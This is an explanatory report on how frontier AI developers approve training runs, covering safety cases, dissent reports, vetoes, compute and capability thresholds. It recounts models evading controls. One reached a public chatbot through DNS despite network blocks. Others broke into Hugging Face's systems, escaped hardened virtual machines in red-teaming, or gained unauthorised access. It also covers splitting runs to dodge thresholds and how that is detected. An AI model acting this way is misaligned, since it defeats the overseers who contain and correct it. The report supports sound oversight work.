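OpenAI's approval for training runs came out of a security incident. In July 2026 an unreleased research model got around its controls during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wrote about the incident in August and said it was working towards clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it". IT departments settle such questions before the work begins. In August OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that this was partly because its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the company's highest category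 of hacking ability.

The guidelines followed on 28 September. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier RL run continues. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, but OpenAI doubts that it can match those industries' rigour yet, because new abilities emerge unpredictably as models improve.

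卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, says that the procedure applies to starting a run as well as continuing one. The training team first writes the safety case, which must cover how the team trains the model to behave, confines it and monitors it. In training, for instance, the team should look for faulty tasks that would let the model score highly by cheating, and track whether the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

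Someone from another team then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the safety case and giving an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. This is better than North Dakota's peer review within the team, because a reviewer who has to find fault has a reason to keep looking, and one from a different team has less to lose by delaying the run. A report with few objections also gives the senior reviewers some evidence that the safety case is sound, provided they know the author tried to find flaws.

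The safety case next goes to senior leaders, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each can veto the run. If three reviewers judge independently and each has an even chance of spotting a fatal flaw, the chance of stopping a flawed run is 7 in 8 when any one of them can veto it, compared with 1 in 2 when they decide by majority. Vetoes also produce more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to one sound run in 20, vetoes would block about 14% of sound runs, while a majority vote would block less than 1%. The extra protection is probably worth the false alarms when the team can fix and resubmit a run within a few days.

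The reviewers may not be so independent in practice. aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* describes a July 2026 reorganisation that put OpenAI's safety teams under a vice president of research and safety, who reports to the chief research officer. A head of safety under that vice president might have to veto a run that the chief research officer wants. The published accounts also leave open whether the chief executive can override a veto. If the chief executive can, the reviewers are closer to advisers than to a change authority.

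Approval comes with conditions that apply throughout the run. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert by its deadline, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI should also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone discovers a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security hole. Mathenge and Hall have a similar rule for standard changes after an incident, but it matters more here because a company may run many training jobs on the same infrastructure, so one security hole could invalidate all their safety cases.

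The guidelines also make the senior leader of a run directly responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and they make safety part of performance reviews. This seems fair, since the leader wanted the run and decides how much time the team spends on safeguards. The Safety and Security Committee should be able to see the safety cases, and auditors should have enough access to check whether they are true.

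OpenAI was still implementing these recommendations when it published them, and was working on a framework to codify them. The recommendations also concern frontier RL. An insider could plant a hidden loyalty with the fewest resources through a short fine-tuning run on the company's best model, but the procedure might not cover that run if it uses another training method.

### The pause of September 2026

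OpenAI already had a safety case for at least one experiment before it published the guidelines, and part of that safety case had just proved wrong. On 20 September, a research model in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) recounts from OpenAI's incident report that the model's search tool kept returning irrelevant material and the network blocked the model from reaching search engines directly. The model then found that it could still use the domain name system (DNS), which turns web addresses into numerical ones. It used DNS to send questions to a public chatbot outside the closed environment, first asking for the capital of France.

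The safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. The second held for this run, but OpenAI found other internet requests in its logs whose severity the monitor had underrated. The settings of a separate detector for suspicious DNS traffic excluded the environment where the run took place.

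Sending data out through DNS is a well-known technique in computer security, so a security engineer asked to write a dissent report might well have thought of it. The engineer could also have asked for proof that the detector covered this environment. Both are ordinary concerns in a change review, and a reviewer can raise them without predicting what the finished model will be able to do.

Stopping the run also went badly. Monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether it was supposed to stop. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

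Somebody did answer the alert on this run, so a rule that pauses a run when nobody answers would probably not have helped. An approval should therefore also cover what happens after someone acknowledges an alert. The contingency plan for BYU's database upgrade does this in one line. The equivalent for this run would have been to stop it as soon as the monitor detected that the model had reached the internet, and to discuss it afterwards. OpenAI has since built a central system that can stop the output of research models.

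The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). It covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models and, according to Zinner, any other use of those models with tools. This was much wider than a rollback in IT, which normally reverses one change. OpenAI had found a hole in shared infrastructure, so stopping only the run that exposed it would have left other runs at risk.

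OpenAI said it would verify that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming (attacking its own safeguards to find weaknesses) before starting a fresh run. It limited DNS requests to approved domains and record types, added two independent layers of blocking, and worked on and tested alerts for suspicious DNS traffic. It gave less detail about how it would repair the process for stopping a run. It also decided not to resume training the model involved, which had escaped even though its scoring already penalised escaping.

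OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed frontier training. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that both RL training and internal use of the most advanced models had restarted, with no internet access during frontier training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the company had its strongest models attack the new defences. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (software that imitates a separate computer), to reach the internet by new routes and to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the company disclosed a flaw in widely used software at the same time. The red-teaming therefore gave the people deciding on the restart more evidence than a written assurance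 would have.

Zinner points out that the company that lost control of its model also decided when it was safe to try again. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, has called such failures an engineering problem and welcomes outside auditors. Zinner asks whether auditors see the evidence before the restart or only afterwards. A company that has just lost money for eleven days is under pressure to accept weak evidence, so this would be a good time to require an outside opinion.

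### From research to staff use to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. 日本時事新聞 reports that the review has to assess both the model and the safeguards around it. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release.

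During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, since it can't yet trust the model to behave well. Its reasons for strict control at this stage are also reasons to require approval for training runs. The models have not finished their safety training, and they take huge numbers of actions that no person checks one by one. Research can also involve larger systems than any customer uses. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

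OpenAI staff then begin to use the model for everyday work, where it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk. Before allowing it, the company tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and whether monitoring would detect the attempt. It also replays records of past coding work to see how the model would have behaved.

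In IT terms, the model goes live when staff start using it. Approval for staff use should therefore be at least as demanding as approval for a normal change to the company's own source code, and it is better to treat the most capable models as major changes. If the first approval came only at public release, the model could already have been editing the company's software for weeks.

Before the public release, OpenAI runs more tests and publishes the results, and outside organisations test its most capable models. Staff also review the alerts from the internal stage again. Releasing the model in steps lets reviewers see how it behaved on thousands of real tasks, which a CAB could not learn from a request form for a new system.

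The Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions at each stage, and the SAG may check them but doesn't have to. IT change boards usually have a rule for which changes they review, such as North Dakota's threshold of 50 users. Without such a rule, people who want a quick decision can argue that their case doesn't need SAG review.

OpenAI's rules and intentions have different standing, which the table summarises.

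| Arrangement at OpenAI | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| SAG advises on release, chief executive decides, board can reverse | Adopted in 2025; OpenAI began a rewrite in August 2026 |
| Written reasons for accepting the remaining risk | Adopted in May 2026 |
| Safety review before staff use and before release | Published as a requirement in November 2026 |
| Safety case, dissent report and vetoes for frontier RL | Guidelines of September 2026, then being put into practice |
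| Safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power | Aspiration |
| Shared checks across developers before they build more capable models | Proposal |

The last row comes from an OpenAI post summarised in ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Under the proposal, developers would have to show that their safeguards work before going past agreed limits, and the first check would assess how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI has not proposed an exact limit or said what would count as passing. It argues that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind competitors. Anthropic gave the same reason for changing its own policy.

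### Anthropic and the pledge to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to have a firmer rule on training. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Under that policy, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

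The 2025 version applied this to training in progress. Staff compared the model in training with an existing model that needed stronger security. If the new model was as capable and that security wasn't ready, training had to pause. Nobody had to approve the start of the run. In IT terms, the rule was a condition attached to a change already under way, like a rollback trigger. However, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of that period allowed interim measures when the company could not introduce the required safeguards immediately.

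Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw the policy, decided whether the safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead, they had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. Telling the board gives it a chance to object, but is a weaker check than requiring its approval.

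Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls the old rule a binary trigger and the new approach more flexible. One executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Time also reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. An appendix to version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers commitments related to competitors.

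The change matters for the design of an approval scheme because it replaced a test of the model with a judgement about the market. Engineers can at least measure whether a model has passed a capability threshold, but whether the company leads the race is a matter of opinion. Executives who want to continue can usually point to a rival who seems close. However, a company that expects to break a strict rule under pressure may do better with a looser rule that it will follow.

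The current policy, version 3.4, has been in force since 8 July 2026. Anthropic organises it around a roadmap for safety work, published risk reports and outside review of those reports. This is closer to a periodic audit than to change approval. An audit can reveal risks that build up across many small changes, which a reviewer looking at one request at a time would miss, but it can come after the training run that created the risk.

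Anthropic has still paused training without the old pledge. In *Claude Tried to Hack Its Way Out of Anthropic's Sandbox* (Tech Times UK, 1 September 2026), Patel reports that the company halted high-risk training and then strengthened security after Claude gained unauthorised access to systems. But a rule requiring a pause is meant for cases where stopping would be expensive and the evidence is ambiguous, and one pause after an obvious incident is weak evidence of what would happen in those cases.

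### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Google DeepMind mainly requires approvals for release. Under the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches one of the company's capability thresholds can go to general release only after a corporate governance body finds its safety case adequate. The company named several councils that could make this decision, including its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. In September 2025 it extended safety-case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced skills in AI research.

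That extension addresses the same risk as OpenAI's internal stage, but only for one kind of ability. The framework provides for tests at intervals during development, but not for separate approval to start each training run. It also leaves considerable discretion over which council decides, and does not specify who could overrule that council.

METR, which evaluates AI models, made an early comparison of three developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All three policies set conditions for halting both development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate, but they expressed only an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties. Such conditions are less useful if nobody outside the project is responsible for deciding when they apply.

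Microsoft is clearer about who decides. Under its Frontier Governance Framework (2025), the test results and a recommendation go to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, who decide on deployment themselves or through delegates. Whoever writes the recommendation has to argue that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Microsoft also promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. As at Google DeepMind, the formal approval comes before deployment, and training continues unless someone identifies a reason to stop.

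### The classes that are missing

The table sets the four developers side by side. The entries for Google DeepMind and Microsoft describe their 2025 policies.

| Developer | Approval before training | Approval before use or release | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, for frontier RL, under the September 2026 guidelines | Yes, before staff use and again before release | Training: senior reviewers, each with a veto. Release: chief executive, advised by the SAG | Release: the board. Training: unclear |
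| Anthropic | No general pledge to pause since February 2026 | Yes, under the 2025 policy, if the model needed stronger safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2025 policy | No one named for individual decisions; the board heard beforehand |
| Google DeepMind | No approval for each run | Yes, for models past a capability threshold | A corporate council | Not stated |
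| Microsoft | No approval for each run | Yes | Executive officers or their delegates | Not stated |

Nearly all of these approvals correspond to the major class. They involve senior people, a written case and a model near the frontier. The developers publish much less about ordinary work, such as who can start a small experiment or fine-tune an existing model for a new customer. They must have some internal rules for this, if only because chips are expensive and have to be allocated. But under a rule that only rations chips, a cheap run on a powerful model would get little scrutiny.

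The closest equivalent to a standard change is in OpenAI's governance framework, but it applies only to reporting. The company reviews its published risk report on its most capable models every six months. It need not update the report if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the European code of practice. The last exemption depends on a comparison with something already assessed. InvGate's rule is stricter because a change does not qualify as standard just by resembling one already assessed.

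Outsiders also can't see how the approvals work in practice. OpenAI has published only a summary of the safety case that failed in September, so readers can't tell whether the plan for stopping the run was missing or whether staff didn't follow it. The developers also don't publish figures comparable to the FCA's for banks. They could report each year how many runs reviewers vetoed or sent back, and how often a dissent report changed the plan, without revealing anything about the models.

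## Defining a training run and setting tiers by compute

BYU's database upgrade was easy to recognise as one change because it moved the database from one version number to another during a four-hour window. Training has no such clear boundaries. A developer may pre-train a model for three months, restart the job thirty times, adjust the data, average a few checkpoints and then put the result through several rounds of reinforcement learning. To apply a rule that requires approval for each "training run", the developer must first decide how many runs this work includes.

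The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how the Commission interprets the EU's AI Act, count the large pre-training run and everything the developer does to the model afterwards, even after release, as part of one model. This works for the law's purposes, because the company then has one set of documents to keep up to date. But a whole model is too large a unit for approval, since a decision in January would cover an RL run in September that nobody had yet thought of. A single job submitted to the cluster is too small, because a crash at 3 am would leave thousands of chips idle until someone could approve a restart.

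### What one approval covers

A workable definition of a run is all the training that fits one approved plan, however many jobs it takes. The plan should state the starting checkpoint, the type of training, where the data comes from, how much compute the training may use, which systems the model can reach and when the work ends. Anything outside the plan needs a new approval. North Dakota applies a similar rule to its engineers, who may carry out only the approved steps in the approved window.

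| Event | New run? | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Restart after a crash | No | Log it, provided the code, data and settings are the same |
| Restart after a safety stop | No, but the approval lapses | Whoever approved the run must agree before it resumes |
| Extension | Only past the approved maximum | Get approval before passing the maximum, based on the new total |
| Changed data mix | Only if there is a new source | Log changes in proportion; get approval for new sources |
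| RL stage | Yes | Always get a separate approval |
| Merged checkpoint | Only if the parents come from different runs | Treat the merged model as untested, and add up its parents' compute |
| Batch of small experiments | One run for the whole batch | Cap each job and the total, and list the permitted starting checkpoints |

The software that launches jobs can't distinguish a crash from a safety stop, so the policy has to. The reasons for approving a run still hold after a crash, but they may not after an incident like OpenAI's in September 2026, because the approvers had relied on an assumption about internet access that turned out to be false.

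RL needs its own approval, even if the same team starts it the morning after pre-training ends, from the final checkpoint. A pre-training plan contains almost nothing an RL reviewer would want to know, because pre-training has no grader that the model could learn to cheat, and the model does not use tools or run code.

Raising the share of computer code in the data from 20% to 30% is an ordinary research decision, but adding a collection of virology papers, or a large set of answers written by another model, could change what the model can do or how it behaves. New data is also an obvious place for an insider to hide an instruction. The plan should therefore identify each dataset by a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents. The code changes if anyone alters them.

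Merging is easy to overlook because it takes minutes and uses almost no compute, but averaging the weights of two models produces a model that nobody has tested. Averaging checkpoints from one run is a common way to finish it and can be covered by that run's approval.

For small experiments, one approval might allow up to 200 jobs of 10^21 FLOP each, or 2 × 10^23 in total, starting from any of three named small models. Nobody may use the resulting checkpoints for other work, and a team that wants to build on one has to propose a new run. Such an approval is close to a standard change, and it means researchers don't have to wait for a separate approval for every idea.

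### Estimating compute before the start

A team can estimate its compute before it trains anything. The usual formula applies to a dense model, in which every parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) helps to process every token (a word or part of a word):

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. For a planned model with 200 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens, the estimated training compute is 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

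The other common method multiplies the number of chips by the running time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the fraction of that speed the team expects to achieve. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 of them would need about 105 days for this run. A reviewer can use one method to check the other. If the team has reserved the same chips for 200 days, it either expects them to sit idle about half the time or plans more training than it has described.

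*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU, compared 23 pairs of estimates from the two methods and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. It recommends reporting both figures and using their geometric mean, the square root of their product. If the hardware method gave 5.0 × 10^25 for the run above, the figure to use would be about 4.2 × 10^25.

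The European Commission accepts any method of estimating training compute that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. A run estimated at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore use 1.04 × 10^25 and cross the EU's threshold of 10^25. It would be prudent to treat any run estimated to come within 25% of a threshold as having crossed it.

Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so the formula should count only the active parameters. If 40 billion of the 200 billion parameters are active for each token, the estimate falls to 7.2 × 10^24. The request form should therefore have separate boxes for total and active parameters.

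RL compute is harder to estimate because the model has to generate its attempts before anyone can grade them, and even the attempts the team throws away use compute. Suppose the 200-billion-parameter model makes 64 attempts at each of a million tasks and writes 20,000 tokens per attempt. Generating those 1.28 trillion tokens takes about 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP. If the team trains on the best eighth of the attempts, adjusting the weights takes another 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. A team that counted only the weight adjustments would report just over a quarter of the total.

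The European Commission requires developers to count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including data they discard. If a model writes 100 samples and the team keeps ten, the compute for all 100 counts. RL attempts presumably count for the same reason. Erben and colleagues would certainly include them, because the attempts depend on the model's current state and are of little use for training any other model.

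The Commission's guidelines leave out the compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and training a separate grader. They also leave out the compute used to train the "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. A company could therefore use 10^26 FLOP to train a large model, distil it into a small one for 10^24 and count only the smaller figure for the small model. An internal form should list the parent model even if its compute does not count.

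Nobody knows before an RL run how long the attempts will be or how soon progress will level off, so it is safer to approve a maximum, in FLOP or chip-hours, and let the team request more than to rely on a forecast of compute use. The software that launches the job can stop it at the limit.

The team should apply once it has allocated the chips. Erben and colleagues say this typically happens three to four weeks before a large run begins. A board that meets weekly could consider the request in that time without delaying the start.

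### Thresholds in law and in proposals

Governments have used compute mainly to decide which developers must report and test. The table lists the main thresholds as of late 2026.

| Rule | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP (indicative) | Technical documents, a copyright policy, a public summary of training data | In force |
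| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the Commission, risk assessment, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force |
| EU rule for modified models | One-third of the original model's compute | The company that modified the model takes on a provider's duties | In force, as guidance |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Public reports on new models, incident reports; a published safety framework from large developers | In force |
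| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Published safety plans, incident reports | Signed; due to take effect in January 2027 |
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Monitoring above the lower figure, a ban above the higher | Proposal |

Only the last row would stop anyone from training. Among the laws, the EU's comes closest. A developer must estimate its compute before a large pre-training run and notify the Commission within two weeks if it expects to pass 10^25, but it can start without waiting for a reply. It can also argue that its model is not among the most advanced, although its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model.

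The EU duties have applied since August 2025. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand access to a model, require the developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The 10^25 threshold may not last. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. A revision was tentatively scheduled for 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). However, the threshold still appears to be in force, since neither the summary of that year's amendments in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) nor the timeline in European Parliament Research's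 *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, lists a change to it.

The one-third rule covers companies that modify someone else's model. In the example, it would apply to modifications that use more than 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the original model took, the European Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. The Commission admits that few modifications are this large now.

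A developer should not copy this rule for its own models. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, which greatly improved the model's reasoning. That is a quarter of the compute used before post-training, so a one-third rule would have classed one of the best-known advances of 2025 as a minor modification. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a fixed limit. According to the law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have produced a separate covered model. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it on taking office.

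The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, proposes far lower limits than the others because it wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. Erben and colleagues want regulators to concentrate on the ten to twenty most advanced models, and they recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26. Strict rules would begin at 100 times as much compute under their proposal as under MIRI's, mostly because the two have different aims. A company also has to decide what its compute tiers are for before it picks numbers.

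### Fixed limits and the developer's own largest run

Fixed limits are easy to understand and enforce, but they go out of date quickly. Erben and colleagues report that the compute behind notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At fourfold growth, a limit equal to the world's largest run would be less than 2% of the largest run three years later, and a board that started with two or three cases a year would soon have dozens.

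Meanwhile, models just below the limit become more capable as training methods improve. According to research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, these improvements help language models as much as doubling the compute every nine months. At that rate, a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train would take about 1.6 × 10^24 two years later. This growth in efficiency is a reason to lower a fixed limit, even though growing workloads are a reason to raise it.

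The alternative is a relative limit. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known run in the industry. A company rarely knows how much compute its rivals use, so it could define its high tier as any run that uses more than half the compute of its own largest completed run. This tier covers the runs that go beyond the company's experience, where its staff are most likely to be surprised.

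A purely relative limit has two bad effects, however. A start-up whose largest run was 10^22 FLOP would have to treat another tiny run as high-tier. And a company that completes one enormous run would raise the limit for its other runs. If its largest run goes from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, a run of 10^26 drops out of the high tier, although it is no safer than before.

A floor and a cap fix most of this. The high tier could start at half the compute of the developer's largest completed run, but never below 10^24 or above 10^26 FLOP. The medium tier could start at a tenth of that figure. The last column shows where the 3.6 × 10^25 run would fall.

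| Largest completed run | Medium tier starts at | High tier starts at | Tier of the example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 10^23 | 10^24 | High |
| 4 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 | High |
| 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^26 | Medium |

For the largest developers, the medium tier would then begin at the EU's notification threshold and the high tier at California's, so staff would need to remember only one set of numbers. The floor and the cap are judgement calls, and a company could reasonably set either several times higher or lower.

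Compute thresholds also need regular review. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose lowering a compute limit when a model reaches a given level on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models needed. A developer can do this with its own results. If a new model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP matches last year's 10^26 model, the limit should drop to 2 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues recommend that the EU review its threshold twice a year, which seems about right for a company too.

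### Split runs and lineage

Any limit on the size of a run gives people a reason to split runs. Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP and a team launches five jobs of 8 × 10^24 FLOP each. Every job is under the limit, but if each one continues from the previous job's checkpoint, the last checkpoint has received 4 × 10^25 FLOP of training, four times the limit.

The remedy is to count compute by lineage. Each checkpoint gets a record of its parents and the job that produced it, and its lineage total is the compute of every job in its ancestry, with each job counted once. In the example, the totals after each job are 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4.0 × 10^25. The second job crosses the limit, so the team needs the higher approval before starting it. The same rule applies to a team that kept extending a promising model without intending to avoid review.

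Counting each job once matters when models share ancestors. If a base model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP and two teams each fine-tune a copy with 2 × 10^24, a merger of the two copies has a lineage total of 3.4 × 10^25. Adding the two copies' own totals would give 6.4 × 10^25, which counts the base twice. Erben and colleagues note that combining two independently trained models adds their compute without a proportional gain in ability, so even the correct total can overstate what a merger achieves.

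Counting compute by lineage puts one big run and several small ones in the same tier, so a team gains nothing by requesting approval for the big run. The team's plan can cover all five jobs, with a decision point after each.

Lineage counting also puts a short fine-tuning job on the company's best model in the same tier as the model itself. This makes sense if the concern is concealment, but most of these jobs are harmless, and a board could not examine them all. The form therefore needs a second number, the compute added since the last individual approval. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B, a large model from Meta, used about 1% as much compute as its pre-training. A limit of 0.5% of pre-training compute would let small adjustments through and send a full fine-tuning stage like Llama's to an approver. The limit has to apply to the running total, or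 a team could make ten additions of 0.4% without anyone reviewing the result. No compute limit will catch a determined insider, who may need very little compute.

Inside a company, the software that launches jobs can automatically record which checkpoint each job loads, but outsiders have a harder task. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, consider how cloud companies could detect customers who split a large run to stay below a legal threshold. They compare this to splitting a bank deposit to avoid a reporting rule. They look at three ways to evade the threshold: running jobs one after another, running them in parallel across several accounts or clouds, and disguising training as another workload, such as a weather simulation.

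The method first classifies each job by its total operations, its speed and the bandwidth between its machines. A job that exceeds all three limits is classed as training, and one that exceeds any of them as possible training. The limit on total operations for a single job is deliberately low, perhaps 10^24 where the legal threshold is 10^26. The cloud company then adds up each customer's suspicious jobs over every period of time, grouping jobs that run in sequence and parallel jobs that exchange a lot of data. If the total operations or combined speed is too high, someone inspects the customer.

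Seferis and Fist argue that customers can't hide a training run from this method by disguising it, because they can add fake activity to a job but cannot remove the operations that training needs. They identify one case where the method fails. If a developer could train parts of a model almost independently and combine them at the end, the jobs would exchange too little data to be linked. Researchers have already cut the data exchange about 500-fold, but only for models of up to a billion parameters on four servers of eight chips each.

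Seferis and Fist base their conclusion on assumptions and did not test the method on real workloads. They note that the public datasets of cloud jobs do not represent frontier training. They also assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host such runs, that those companies know who their customers are, and that they will share what they see. The last assumption is probably the weakest, since it requires cooperation between competitors and between governments.

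The cloud method adds up jobs by customer, whereas lineage counting follows the weights. Lineage counting is better within a company, because two teams that each train half of a model would look like separate customers. It also covers the case where the cloud method fails, provided the company treats the final merger as a change that needs approval. It fails if someone copies the weights and loads them without a record, because the copy would then look like a new model with no history. The company can find such copies by comparing the compute that teams used with the compute that approvers allowed.

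Regulators can limit hardware instead of runs. The MIRI draft would require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes how someone could evade that rule by secretly training a model across thousands of small clusters, each below the limit, connected over the internet. MIRI therefore added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes per cluster. In a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments, this nearly doubles the evader's cost and requires five times as many sites. The scheme remains possible, but more sites mean more technicians who might report it.

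### How well compute predicts risk

The best argument for setting tiers by compute is that it can be estimated before training starts, whereas a capability test needs a trained model. Large-scale compute use is also hard to hide or misreport because it leaves traces in reserved chips and electricity bills. An approver can check the compute estimate by multiplication, without understanding the team's methods.

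More compute reliably improves a model's average skill at predicting text, but its performance on any particular task is much less predictable. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. Early versions could hardly do arithmetic, and the ability appeared rather suddenly at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from the way tests are scored, but a reviewer who wants to know whether a model can complete a dangerous task will care about the jump either way.

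A small amount of extra training can substantially improve a model's abilities. Erben and colleagues describe a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of its original compute. Training runs that use a lot of compute can also be harmless. The European Commission notes that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech, or to play chess, is not a general-purpose model, even though its compute is well above the figure for one.

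Training compute also doesn't include the compute a model uses after training. Many models now work through a problem at length before they answer, and they do better with more compute. The weights and the lineage total stay the same whether one copy answers a question in a second or 10,000 copies work on it for a week. A form for internal deployment should record how much compute the model may use, as well as how much went into making it.

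*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats compute as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. In a company's scheme, a high compute tier should be enough to send a run to a more senior approver, but a low tier should not be enough to exempt a run from scrutiny. A run that uses little compute may still produce a capable model if it starts from a strong model, trains on a strong model's outputs or uses a much better method. Before such a run goes ahead, someone has to estimate what the model will be able to do.

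## Setting tiers by capability

A company has to approve a training run before it can test what the resulting model is able to do, so the capability tier of a proposed run is always partly a prediction. An IT team, by contrast, can try out a new database version on a spare machine before approving an upgrade.

The company can forecast the model's abilities from smaller runs. It can also assume that the new model will be at least as capable as the one it starts from, or approve the run in stages and test the model at agreed checkpoints. A scheme should probably use all three methods, because each works badly for some kinds of run.

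Despite this difficulty, developers have mostly built their safety policies around capability. METR counted twelve companies with published policies in December 2025. Every policy in its original comparison used capability thresholds, defined levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, argues that capability indicates risk better than compute does and is easier to measure than risk itself. The Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) adds that capability thresholds alone can miss how people will use a system after its release.

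### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three areas of capability and sets two thresholds in each. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat.

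| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice with basic training to create a known threat | Helps an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without people |
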